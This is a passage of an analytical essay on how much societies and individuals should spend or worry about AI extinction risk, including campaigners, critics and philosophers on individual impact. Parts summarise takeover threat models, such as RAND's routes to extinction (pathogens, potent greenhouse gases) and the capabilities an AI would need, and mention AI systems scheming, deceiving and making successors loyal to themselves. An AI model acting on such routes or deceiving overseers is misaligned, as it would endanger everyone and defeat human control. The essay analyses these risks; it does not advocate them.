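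Shulman and Thornley object that the argument justifies too much spending. At $10 million a life, Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives would justify spending $1,000 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year, to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million. For the 340 million Americans now alive, the same reduction is worth $34 million. Shulman and Thornley think voters would soon remove a government that acted on the larger figure, because it would have to raise taxes sharply, cut pensions and medical care, and perhaps build underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation.

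They also argue that such a government would gain little extra safety, because the best projects already pass the ordinary test and later ones have less risk left to reduce. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but whichever came second would cut it by only a quarter of a point. Citizens who do care about the far future could still choose to pay to protect it. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe.

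In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. His first point is that risk accumulates. Humanity would have to survive this century and ten million more to reach 10¹⁶ lives. If every century carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about 100 centuries, or 10¹¹ lives at a billion people per century. Bostrom's tiny cut in risk would then save about 1,000 lives instead of 100 million.

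One reply is that the present may be unusually dangerous and later centuries could be much safer. Jones cites the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest we may live in such a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. This may be right, but the value of acting now then depends on a guess about how safe the next ten million centuries will be.

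Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake, because a large enough stake can justify almost anything. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's calculation, but it has little force against the other two. Jones uses a 1% risk. Shulman and Thornley's projects lower each American's risk of death by more than five in 10,000. That is a larger reduction than the one in 10,000 often used in studies of the value of a statistical life, and larger than the reduction people get from buying smoke alarms.

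### How much the guesses matter

All these calculations start from probabilities that nobody can check. Bostrom compares such a risk to a cave that looks empty but might contain a hungry lion. A sensible person treats the cave as dangerous until they know more. Shulman and Thornley add that the estimates don't have to be accurate, since a risk above some low value is often enough to justify action. This argument works well for cheap measures, but not for a budget of 8% of GDP, which could be far too high or low depending on whose estimate one believes.

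The effect of the spending is even harder to estimate. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that their projects would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is still a judgement. Their estimate could be about a third too high and the projects would still break even. Jones is more open about how little anyone knows. He lets effectiveness vary from zero to almost complete. This is a large part of why the best amount to spend is zero in a third of his simulations.

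A society may also be willing to pay more than it can usefully spend. For the United States, 8.1% of GDP would be about $2.3 trillion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. There are certainly more now, but no field could grow fast enough to use that much money well. It would make more sense to raise spending in stages and continue only while the next project looks worth its price.

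Safety measures can also do harm that never appears in a budget. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present, because rules would hinder a technology that brings extraordinary benefits. If AI finds cures for diseases, delaying it would lose lives as well as money. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI lowered death rates. He leaves this out of his newer model because he assumes there that companies will develop AI.

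*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* invokes the precautionary principle in international law against McGinnis. Under the Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. Governments can still choose the cheapest measure that works, but the principle doesn't specify how much delay in AI development they should accept. McGinnis's objection is serious when applied to a pause in AI development, but much weaker when applied to funding safety research, which need not delay anything.

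### Current spending

Spending on AI safety is small by most of these standards, but it is growing quickly. In 2020 it was around $50 million, according to an estimate that Growiec and Prettner quote. The main funders listed by Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, gave about $570 million in 2025, of which $409 million came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The total expected for 2026 is about $1.9 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation.

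These totals are rough because funders give to one another, so some money is counted twice, and many entries are best guesses. An earlier version of the list, the *ai safety funder bulletin*, projected $350 million in 2026 from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy by doubling the figure reported for the first half of the year. The later version gives $200 million. The list also leaves out government spending and AI companies' spending on their own safety research. Britain, for example, announced another £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute in October 2026, along with £100 million for a laboratory to guard against biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

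AI companies raised $211 billion from investors in 2025, according to figures from Crunchbase and HumanX reported by Çelebi (2026). That is about $370 for every dollar on Manifund's list for that year.

How far current spending falls short depends on which calculation one accepts. Jones thinks at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. For the United States alone, that would be about $290 billion, or 150 times what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. Shulman and Thornley's list includes up to $10 billion for AI over a decade, and donors are about to exceed that rate without any help from the US government. Their reasoning could still justify more spending, because they want governments to fund every project that passes the test, and they drew up their list when the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risks from AI.

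Nearly all the money on Manifund's list comes from a few very rich donors, who are paying for a benefit that everyone shares. Jones ends by asking whether governments should instead tax GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. That would move part of the cost onto the companies whose work creates the risk.

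## The argument that everyone should be alarmed

People who want the public to be alarmed about AI don't expect governments to impose anything as drastic as Jones's tax until voters insist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for alarm in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman wrote a version for a general audience, *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, tries to explain why most people ignore the danger.

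Between them they argue roughly as follows:

1. AI far more capable than people may be only a few years away, and it could well kill everyone.
2. The companies building it won't stop, because each expects its rivals to carry on.
3. No government or international body has taken on the job of stopping them.
4. Governments could do it, but they respond to pressure from voters, and public calm suggests to them that AI can wait.
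5. So ordinary people should treat the danger as urgent and make sure politicians know it.

The division-of-responsibility argument also holds that bodies with money and authority can lower the risk. But a citizen can safely leave the matter to them only if they will act without pressure, and Yudkowsky, Soares and the others deny that they will.

### How near and how large

Yudkowsky and Soares are about as certain as anyone in the debate. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add that they are not exaggerating. Soares told PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd* that the publisher wanted the subtitle to say that superhuman AI "will" kill us all. He and Yudkowsky fought for "would", because the disaster depends on somebody building superhuman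 AI and people can still change course.

Bregman relies on track records. For years he agreed with critics who called AI a con, and then he checked how their predictions had turned out. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by one of them, the commentator Ed Zitron, and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

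Kokotajlo was later the lead author of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and in 2030 release biological weapons that kill most of humanity within hours. Bregman says the world is five months ahead of this scenario, a comparison he takes from the blog of Kokotajlo's own organisation. He also cites METR, an independent research group that investigated Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. AI led 1% of Anthropic's AI research tasks in March and 26% in August.

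All this is good evidence that AI is improving fast and that people who expected it to stall were wrong, but much weaker evidence that it will cause extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. Zitron's position is also an easy one to argue against. Barak, who works at OpenAI, plainly doesn't think AI is a con, but he predicts that it will improve most people's lives.

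The case for alarm doesn't depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction. He still endorsed the book and called for "prudent steps to guard against worst-case outcomes".

### Why the people in charge carry on

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the leading lab catches its AI systems making their successor loyal to themselves, and keeps going because China is two months behind. Coxon described much the same reasoning among real colleagues. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, gives the sunk cost effect as another reason companies keep going. They have spent billions of dollars on superintelligence, and people who have invested heavily in something tend to stick with it long after they should have stopped.

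Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one country bans superintelligence, developers elsewhere will carry on, and that country's citizens will die along with everyone else. They therefore want an international treaty. They point out that countries have backed away from dangerous technologies before, including the largest nuclear warheads and some of the worst biological weapons.

No one has yet taken charge of getting such a treaty. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, describes dinners at which guests worried about AI brought up terrorists using chatbots. An elected official replied that he was far more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. Soares says various officials in Washington share this fear, but they can't solve the problem unless many more join them, in the United States and abroad. In November 2026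 a congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe "for us to regulate this industry", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). Her job includes writing such regulations, but her question shows how little one worried legislator can do alone.

The claim that nobody has taken on the task is true of a ban on superintelligence but less true of smaller measures, such as testing AI models.

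In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, argues that the US government could easily stop the race if that were truly its top priority. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence. They need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. But Wiblin says the issue isn't yet extremely important to them, so politicians, who are very scared of public opinion, haven't had to make it a priority.

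PauseAI says in its *Email Builder*, a tool for writing to politicians, that AI risk needs to become "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows about it. A politician who privately fears AI may say nothing because colleagues might laugh. Each person who keeps quiet for that reason makes the fear look more eccentric to the next person.

The evidence on whether public pressure moves governments comes from history, from the nuclear freeze campaign to recent AI laws. Bregman has argued that a small group of citizens could set off mass resistance to the AI race. His precedents in the Otago Daily Times' *Tempering the power of the machine* include the temperance activists who got the US Congress to pass a constitutional amendment banning alcohol. Americans repealed the ban in 1933, so the example shows that a movement can win a drastic law but not that the law will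 work.

### Why most people stay calm

Anyone who argues that the danger is this great has to explain why most people seem untroubled. PauseAI says the subject is awkward to raise and hard to believe or understand, and that even people who accept the danger struggle to act on it. People fear ridicule, and politicians don't want to look ignorant about a technical topic. Some researchers have feared for their careers. Bengio, one of the field's pioneers, has said he probably didn't want to think too much about the possibility that his life's work was dangerous.

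PauseAI also blames normalcy bias, the tendency to assume in an emergency that life will go on as usual, which it says affects about 80% of people in disasters. When terrorists attacked the World Trade Center in 2001, survivors waited an average of six minutes before starting to leave, and about 1,000 people stopped to shut down computers and finish other office tasks. AI also doesn't trigger instinctive fear, as heights and large animals with sharp teeth do. And many people have predicted the end of the world, and they have always been wrong. PauseAI asks its supporters to be patient with anyone who thinks this is one more doomsday cult.

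However, preparation prevents some disasters. Oliver spent two years as a journalist reporting on the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Almost nothing went wrong, and many people concluded that the warnings had been silly. Oliver thinks little went wrong because thousands of people had spent two years fixing the dates. But specialists did that work while most people got on with their lives, so the example fits the division-of-responsibility argument at least as well as the case for alarm.

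PauseAI's account could explain why people would dismiss a real danger, but people would dismiss an imaginary one for many of the same reasons, so the account can't show whether the danger from AI is real. It also leaves out people who aren't in denial, like Barak, who has thought about the danger and decided that worrying would do no good.

PauseAI's list includes the comfortable belief that "smart people in charge" will make sure everything is okay. This bears directly on the argument for leaving the problem to others. The belief was correct for the asteroid 2024 YR4, because the right people were already working on it. Whether it is a bias in the case of AI depends on whether anyone is doing the equivalent work.

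### What they ask people to do

According to Kevin Foster's *Do we really need to panic about AI?* (2026), Bregman asks people in the video version of his essay to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to others about the danger. PauseAI's *Take action* includes all four and adds petitions, flyers, social media posts and lobbying. It describes emails to politicians as "completely overpowered", gamers' slang for unfairly effective. ControlAI, another group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, offers tools in *How You Can Help* for contacting lawmakers in one to three minutes, and small tasks for people who can spare five minutes a week.

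Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to pledge to join a march in Washington, which will go ahead only if 100,000 people sign up. They explain that a large march can be powerful but a small one can send the wrong message. The condition also deals with part of the free-rider problem, because nobody who pledges risks travelling to Washington for a small march, but it doesn't remove the temptation to let others march instead. An undated count on the pledge page shows 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target.

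They also want people to talk about extinction openly. Some campaigners talk about job losses or data centres' water use instead, hoping these concerns will be easier to accept. Soares thinks that listeners notice when someone is arguing from a secondary worry, and that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop superintelligence. There may also be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to this one.

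PauseAI goes further and tells supporters to leave out caveats by default, giving them only in footnotes or when someone asks. This is hard to reconcile with Soares's appeal to honesty, because nobody can check the estimates of extinction risk.

These are almost all requests for action. Only PauseAI comes close to asking for distress as well, saying that people should react to extinction risks more as they do to life-or-death situations "that fill us with adrenaline". It also warns that stress can paralyse as well as motivate, and it offers activism as a source of hope. Bregman tells people to panic in his title, but nothing on his list requires panic.

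Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask readers to be miserable. The book's last chapter is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope", and Ethics Unwrapped found the chapter more optimistic than its own view of whether people can turn things around. In *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, on the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky say the belief has changed their priorities. Soares left the technology industry in 2014 for a third of his previous salary, and neither is paying into a retirement account, although they say they could afford to retire tomorrow. But they write that living under the threat doesn't have to stop anyone from "fully living the life that you have".

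### Whether the requests match the alarm

Foster finds Bregman's list ludicrous because phoning a senator to ask for AI regulations seems to him a kind of madness if the world is about to end. He compares Bregman's audience with the Italian and German anarchists who went to Spain in the 1930s to fight fascism with guns because they thought debate could not stop it. He suggests that anyone who really believed Bregman would be burning down the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic. Foster doesn't claim to know whether an AI apocalypse is possible, but he distrusts people who warn of one without proposing a proportionate response.

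The best reply is that a response to danger has to work, but it needn't be as extreme as the danger. Someone whose house is on fire calls the fire brigade, a mild act, because the brigade has the equipment to put the fire out. Burning down an AI company's offices would be a serious crime that could kill people, and it would leave every other developer free to continue. Only governments can bind all developers, and in a democracy citizens influence governments by voting, protesting and contacting their representatives.

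Soares and Yudkowsky answer a similar challenge about why, if they are so sure of the end, they don't take out huge thirty-year loans that they will never have to repay. They reply that this is a bad idea because no bank would lend on those terms and they aren't willing to lie to get the money.

The requests also look less feeble when many people act on them. Wiblin says each person has a modest effect, but the public together could have more influence than the AI companies. He would be delighted if readers worked on the problem full time, as Soares does, but he wrote his list for the majority who can't. ControlAI's *How to Help* says its British campaign proved that contacting representatives works, though a campaign group has an obvious interest in saying so.

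The comparison with a fire fails in one respect, because a fire brigade comes when somebody calls. Foster sees little sign that the US government will stop the companies and thinks its leaders are more likely to help them build data centres faster. If he is right, the phone calls may achieve nothing, but that doesn't make violence any more likely to succeed.

Foster's objection counts against the word "panic". Someone who put the risk at 1% would have good reason to do all four things on Bregman's list, and could do them calmly. Fear would help only if it got people to do what they would otherwise put off. People may need that push if Wiblin is right that most people already think AI is moving dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as a priority.

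## The argument that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about

Other writers agree that AI deserves public attention but think extinction is the wrong reason to give it. They make three claims, often in the same article:

1. AI is very unlikely to kill everyone.
2. Talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.
3. The extinction story serves the companies that build AI.

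Each claim could be true without the others. The risk of extinction could be real even if worrying about it draws attention away from more urgent dangers, and even if talking about it helps companies raise money.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Soon after resigning, Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that neither Cooper nor anyone else needed to worry about that. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against unfounded personal attacks and treats his posts as good evidence of what people inside the companies believe. But he doubts that those people know much about how the world works outside their field.

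Marcus argues that even if superintelligent machines existed, wanted to take over, and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He has never seen a "doomer" do so with any sophistication. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt, but he finds it weak. But he also advised "Don't panic. Don't dismiss" in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a note on their book.

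In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that the companies sidestep this by claiming their models will work it out. That claim looks less far-fetched since METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's work on its own models. The process may still stall well short of superintelligence, but it would be rash to stay calm only because one expects it to. Marcus himself presumes that superintelligence will come eventually.

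### The RAND study

A team of sceptics had already tried to answer Marcus's question about how everyone would die. In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

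The three of them tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They took three dangers that people often call existential and worked out how an AI might exploit each one.

They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. If an AI launched them all at the places that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The war would be a catastrophe, but some people would survive and might rebuild.

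Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand who could eventually revive the species. But an attacker could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to 100% lethality, and an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening, which the AI would have to infect or kill by other means.

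The third route was geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate. Speeding up ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The world makes more plastic than that each year, though an AI would have to get the gases made without international monitors noticing.

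So the hypothesis did not quite survive. The team found two routes that it couldn't rule out, although it thought both would be immensely difficult and neither could happen by accident. An AI would need to do four things:

- adopt extinction as an objective
- gain control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough
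- keep itself running after society collapsed, so that it could finish off the survivors

Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these four abilities. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, since developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have already seen it scheme and deceive.

The study is most convincing about physical limits. An AI can't launch warheads that don't exist, however clever it is. But the study can't cover routes its authors never thought of, and an AI more capable than they are might find some.

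The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, objects that an AI that had already taken control would have billions of years to kill everyone. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the AI could order some people to kill others, as rulers have done in past genocides, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. The objection is a good answer to the point about isolated communities, because the AI would have time to hunt them down one by one. But it assumes that people have already lost control for good, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI let everyone live, and the RAND team didn't study that kind of outcome.

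Nor did the team estimate how likely extinction is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a common formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

If the hazard is an AI that sets out to kill everyone, then everyone is exposed, and vulnerability is the chance that the AI would succeed. RAND's work is relevant to vulnerability but provides little information about how likely such an AI is to exist.

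### Why a small risk can still matter

Vermeer found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but he still recommends public measures against it. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The first three would protect people from other people as well as from AI. He thinks safety research is worth funding even for someone who doesn't believe in the extinction risk, because it also reduces smaller harms that are more certain to happen. His position is close to the division-of-responsibility argument, since governments, companies and researchers can do all of this without the public being afraid.

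Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. His conclusion seems hasty, because it depends on how large the benefits and the risk are, and he distrusts attempts to put a number on the risk.

"Very unlikely" can also cover risks that differ by a factor of a thousand. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price replied that the worst failures deserve attention even at low odds. Even a 0.01% chance of extinction, the top of LeCun's range, would mean 34,000 American deaths in expectation. At $10 million a life, removing that risk would be worth $340 billion. A critic who wants governments to spend nothing has to show either that the risk is far smaller than that or that money can't reduce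 it.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

In a 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made an early version of the claim that worrying about extinction distracts from real harm. Their examples included wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Grossman (2026) takes a similar view in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*. He considers AI's problems widespread and multiplying, but finds no "digital demon that kills us all" among them.

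Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) put the case more carefully, in reply to a statement signed by leading AI scientists and executives that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. They accepted that the risk might be rising. But they thought a person using AI maliciously or recklessly could do any damage a rogue AI could, and much sooner. They also believed most signatories expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, society should give more weight to urgent problems such as inequality and the loss of freedom, and use what it learns from them to deal with later ones.

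The point about timing is weaker now that people at the leading companies talk about extinction within a decade. Lazar and colleagues wrote that anyone who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Narayanan has since developed his own view with Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but reject treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

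Many specialists put other dangers first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts were far from agreement. The question covered only the years up to 2030, so it left out any catastrophe expected later.

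In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about anything else, which these rankings can't show. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in the first two experiments, from February and May 2024, and in a larger third one that June.

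| What people rated | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Distraction would appear as negative numbers in the last three rows. Only one number there is negative, and that effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. They were testing dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted for the chance that some effects would appear by luck. Both increases in the top row and the +0.18 remained statistically significant after the adjustment, while the −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

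This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about deepfakes or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, and it doesn't cover parliaments or newsrooms. Someone filling in a survey can rate every danger highly, but a parliament has limited time, and the hours it spends on superintelligence can't go to wrongful arrests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

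In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, the British writer M. F. Robbins (2026) also describes fear of an AI apocalypse as an elite concern, shared by politicians, that has left the public largely unmoved. People react when a survey mentions the dangers of AI before asking about them, but the subject had not featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, which asks Britons to name the country's problems without prompting. Meanwhile, a group of peers, MPs and a bishop had written to the prime minister to support ControlAI's proposal to ban superintelligence. The letter shows that some politicians spend time on extinction, but a critic who calls this a distraction would also have to show that they would otherwise have spent that time on present harms.

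### Who gains from the story

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that technology companies have imposed the extinction story on everyone else, drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and on the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the mistake is to accept this framing at all, before anyone argues about percentages.

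He is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on pandemics or war. But the RAND team didn't work for an AI company and began as sceptics, and they still couldn't rule out extinction.

Marcus makes the more specific accusation that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, with investors putting in billions more each time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT led to both the investment and the fear. It made investors excited about AI, and the faster development that followed made more people afraid of it.

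Companies can also use the story about extinction to ask for favours. Lazar and colleagues warned in 2023 that the rules AI executives were proposing against rogue AI would entrench the executives' own power. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley complained that the heads of AI companies were predicting the end of the world and asking for an exemption from antitrust law "as a reward". Marcus quotes him with approval in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). An exemption could let rivals agree to slow down, but also to fix prices, so lawmakers have good reason to examine any such request closely.

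The companies need not be lying for any of this to be true. Marcus thinks at least some of them believe the warnings, and Ball suspects they have come to believe their own myth. Benthall finds it awkward that the warnings come just before AI companies sell shares to the public, but grants that many founders of AI labs held these fears long ago. The warnings also have a downside for the companies, since they have led legislators and campaigners to ask for limits on the companies' work. Still, a company's self-interest is a reason to check its claims against the work of people who have no product to sell.

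### What these critics want from governments

Hardly any of them want AI left alone. Marcus wants both regulation and liability for companies that cause damage, and he objects to people on the libertarian right who offer liability as a substitute for regulation. Bender and Hanna want regulation based on research into actual harms. Lazar and colleagues wanted new institutions, the precautionary principle and a democratic say in whether anyone should build "god-like AI".

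Michael Lind, an American political writer, is more cautious. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) rejects both self-regulation by the industry and a comprehensive new AI law. He prefers existing laws, modified where necessary, because "There is no 'one' AI", only tools with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, as an ally. In her post, Khan stresses that existing laws already cover AI, but she also calls for pursuing "any new efforts" alongside them, so her position is closer to Marcus's.

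Lind's approach works for harms within one industry, such as a faulty diagnosis, but it works poorly for extinction. A system that escaped human control wouldn't be confined to one industry, and no court could award damages after extinction. Existing law could still help indirectly if penalties for smaller failures made companies more careful.

Robbins objects in particular to ControlAI's draft bill, which covers any resource that might "materially assist" the development of superintelligence and carries penalties of up to life in prison. Robbins argues that it could cover the chips in a phone or a container of rare books being shipped for use in training. If so, that is a reason to draft the bill more narrowly, and someone who thinks extinction is quite likely could agree.

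Private citizens have some control over present harms, as they do over their careers. They can learn to recognise a cloned voice on the phone, or challenge a company's algorithmic decision, so the argument against worrying is weaker for these harms.

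## Whether one person's action can make a difference

The argument that citizens need not worry starts from the premise that a private citizen has almost no control over whether AI wipes out humanity. But with eight billion lives at stake, even that slight control could matter a great deal. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much such tiny effects count, mostly using examples about driving, eating meat and voting.

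### A drive on a sunny Sunday

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. He imagines someone who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, because global warming will happen even if this person stays home and won't happen unless many other people burn fuel too. According to a teaching outline of the paper, he still allows that it may be morally better not to go.

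Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't think it is acceptable to ignore climate change. In a passage quoted in Freiman's *Is It All For Nothing?* (2023), he says that our real obligation is to get governments to prevent the disaster, and that it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working to make such drives illegal. This is close to the division-of-responsibility argument, except that it concerns private sacrifice rather than worry.

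Christopher Freiman, who teaches at West Virginia University's business school, replies that if one drive makes no difference to the climate, then one vote makes no difference to climate policy, and a protest would have been just as effective without any one of the protesters. Political action also takes more effort than it seems to. Marking a ballot takes minutes, but voting well means finding out what the candidates propose, judging whether it would work, and correcting for one's own political bias. Freiman cites a 2009 poll in which only 24% of Americans knew what cap-and-trade was, and more thought it regulated Wall Street than thought it regulated emissions. AI policy is surely no easier to follow.

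Freiman says that "it makes no difference" excuses people from both duties or from neither, and he takes no side on which. Barak tells readers to stop dwelling on doom because they can't control it, but also to hold governments and companies responsible. He needs some reason to think a citizen's political efforts are worth making even though each is so small.

### Small chances and small effects

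The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the idea that one person's act can't matter when very many people are involved. His argument appears in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), published twenty years before Sinnott-Armstrong's paper.

One mistake is to ignore very small chances. When only one life is at stake, people may reasonably disregard a risk of one in a million. But a nuclear engineer who ignored a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people would clearly be acting wrongly. If many reactors each have many parts with this chance of failing on any given day, a catastrophe will come fairly soon.

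Ignoring very small effects is also a mistake. Parfit imagines a thousand wounded, thirsty men in the desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. If everyone kept their water for that reason, the men would get nothing to drink. Parfit concludes that each person ought to pour, provided they know that enough others will.

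He is equally critical of people who give themselves too much credit, because what an act achieves depends on what would have happened without it. In one example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. If five people go, each might claim to have saved twenty lives. But four would have saved all the miners anyway, so the fifth person should go elsewhere and save ten other people.

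### Chickens and T-shirts

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applies this test to shopping. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases then change nothing, but every twenty-fifth leads a farm to raise and kill another 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know which purchase is theirs has a 1 in 25 chance of causing this, and the expected effect is

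1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken.

The answer is the same if the butcher orders in batches of 100 or 1,000. Larger batches make a given purchase less likely to have any effect, but they make the effect larger by the same factor.

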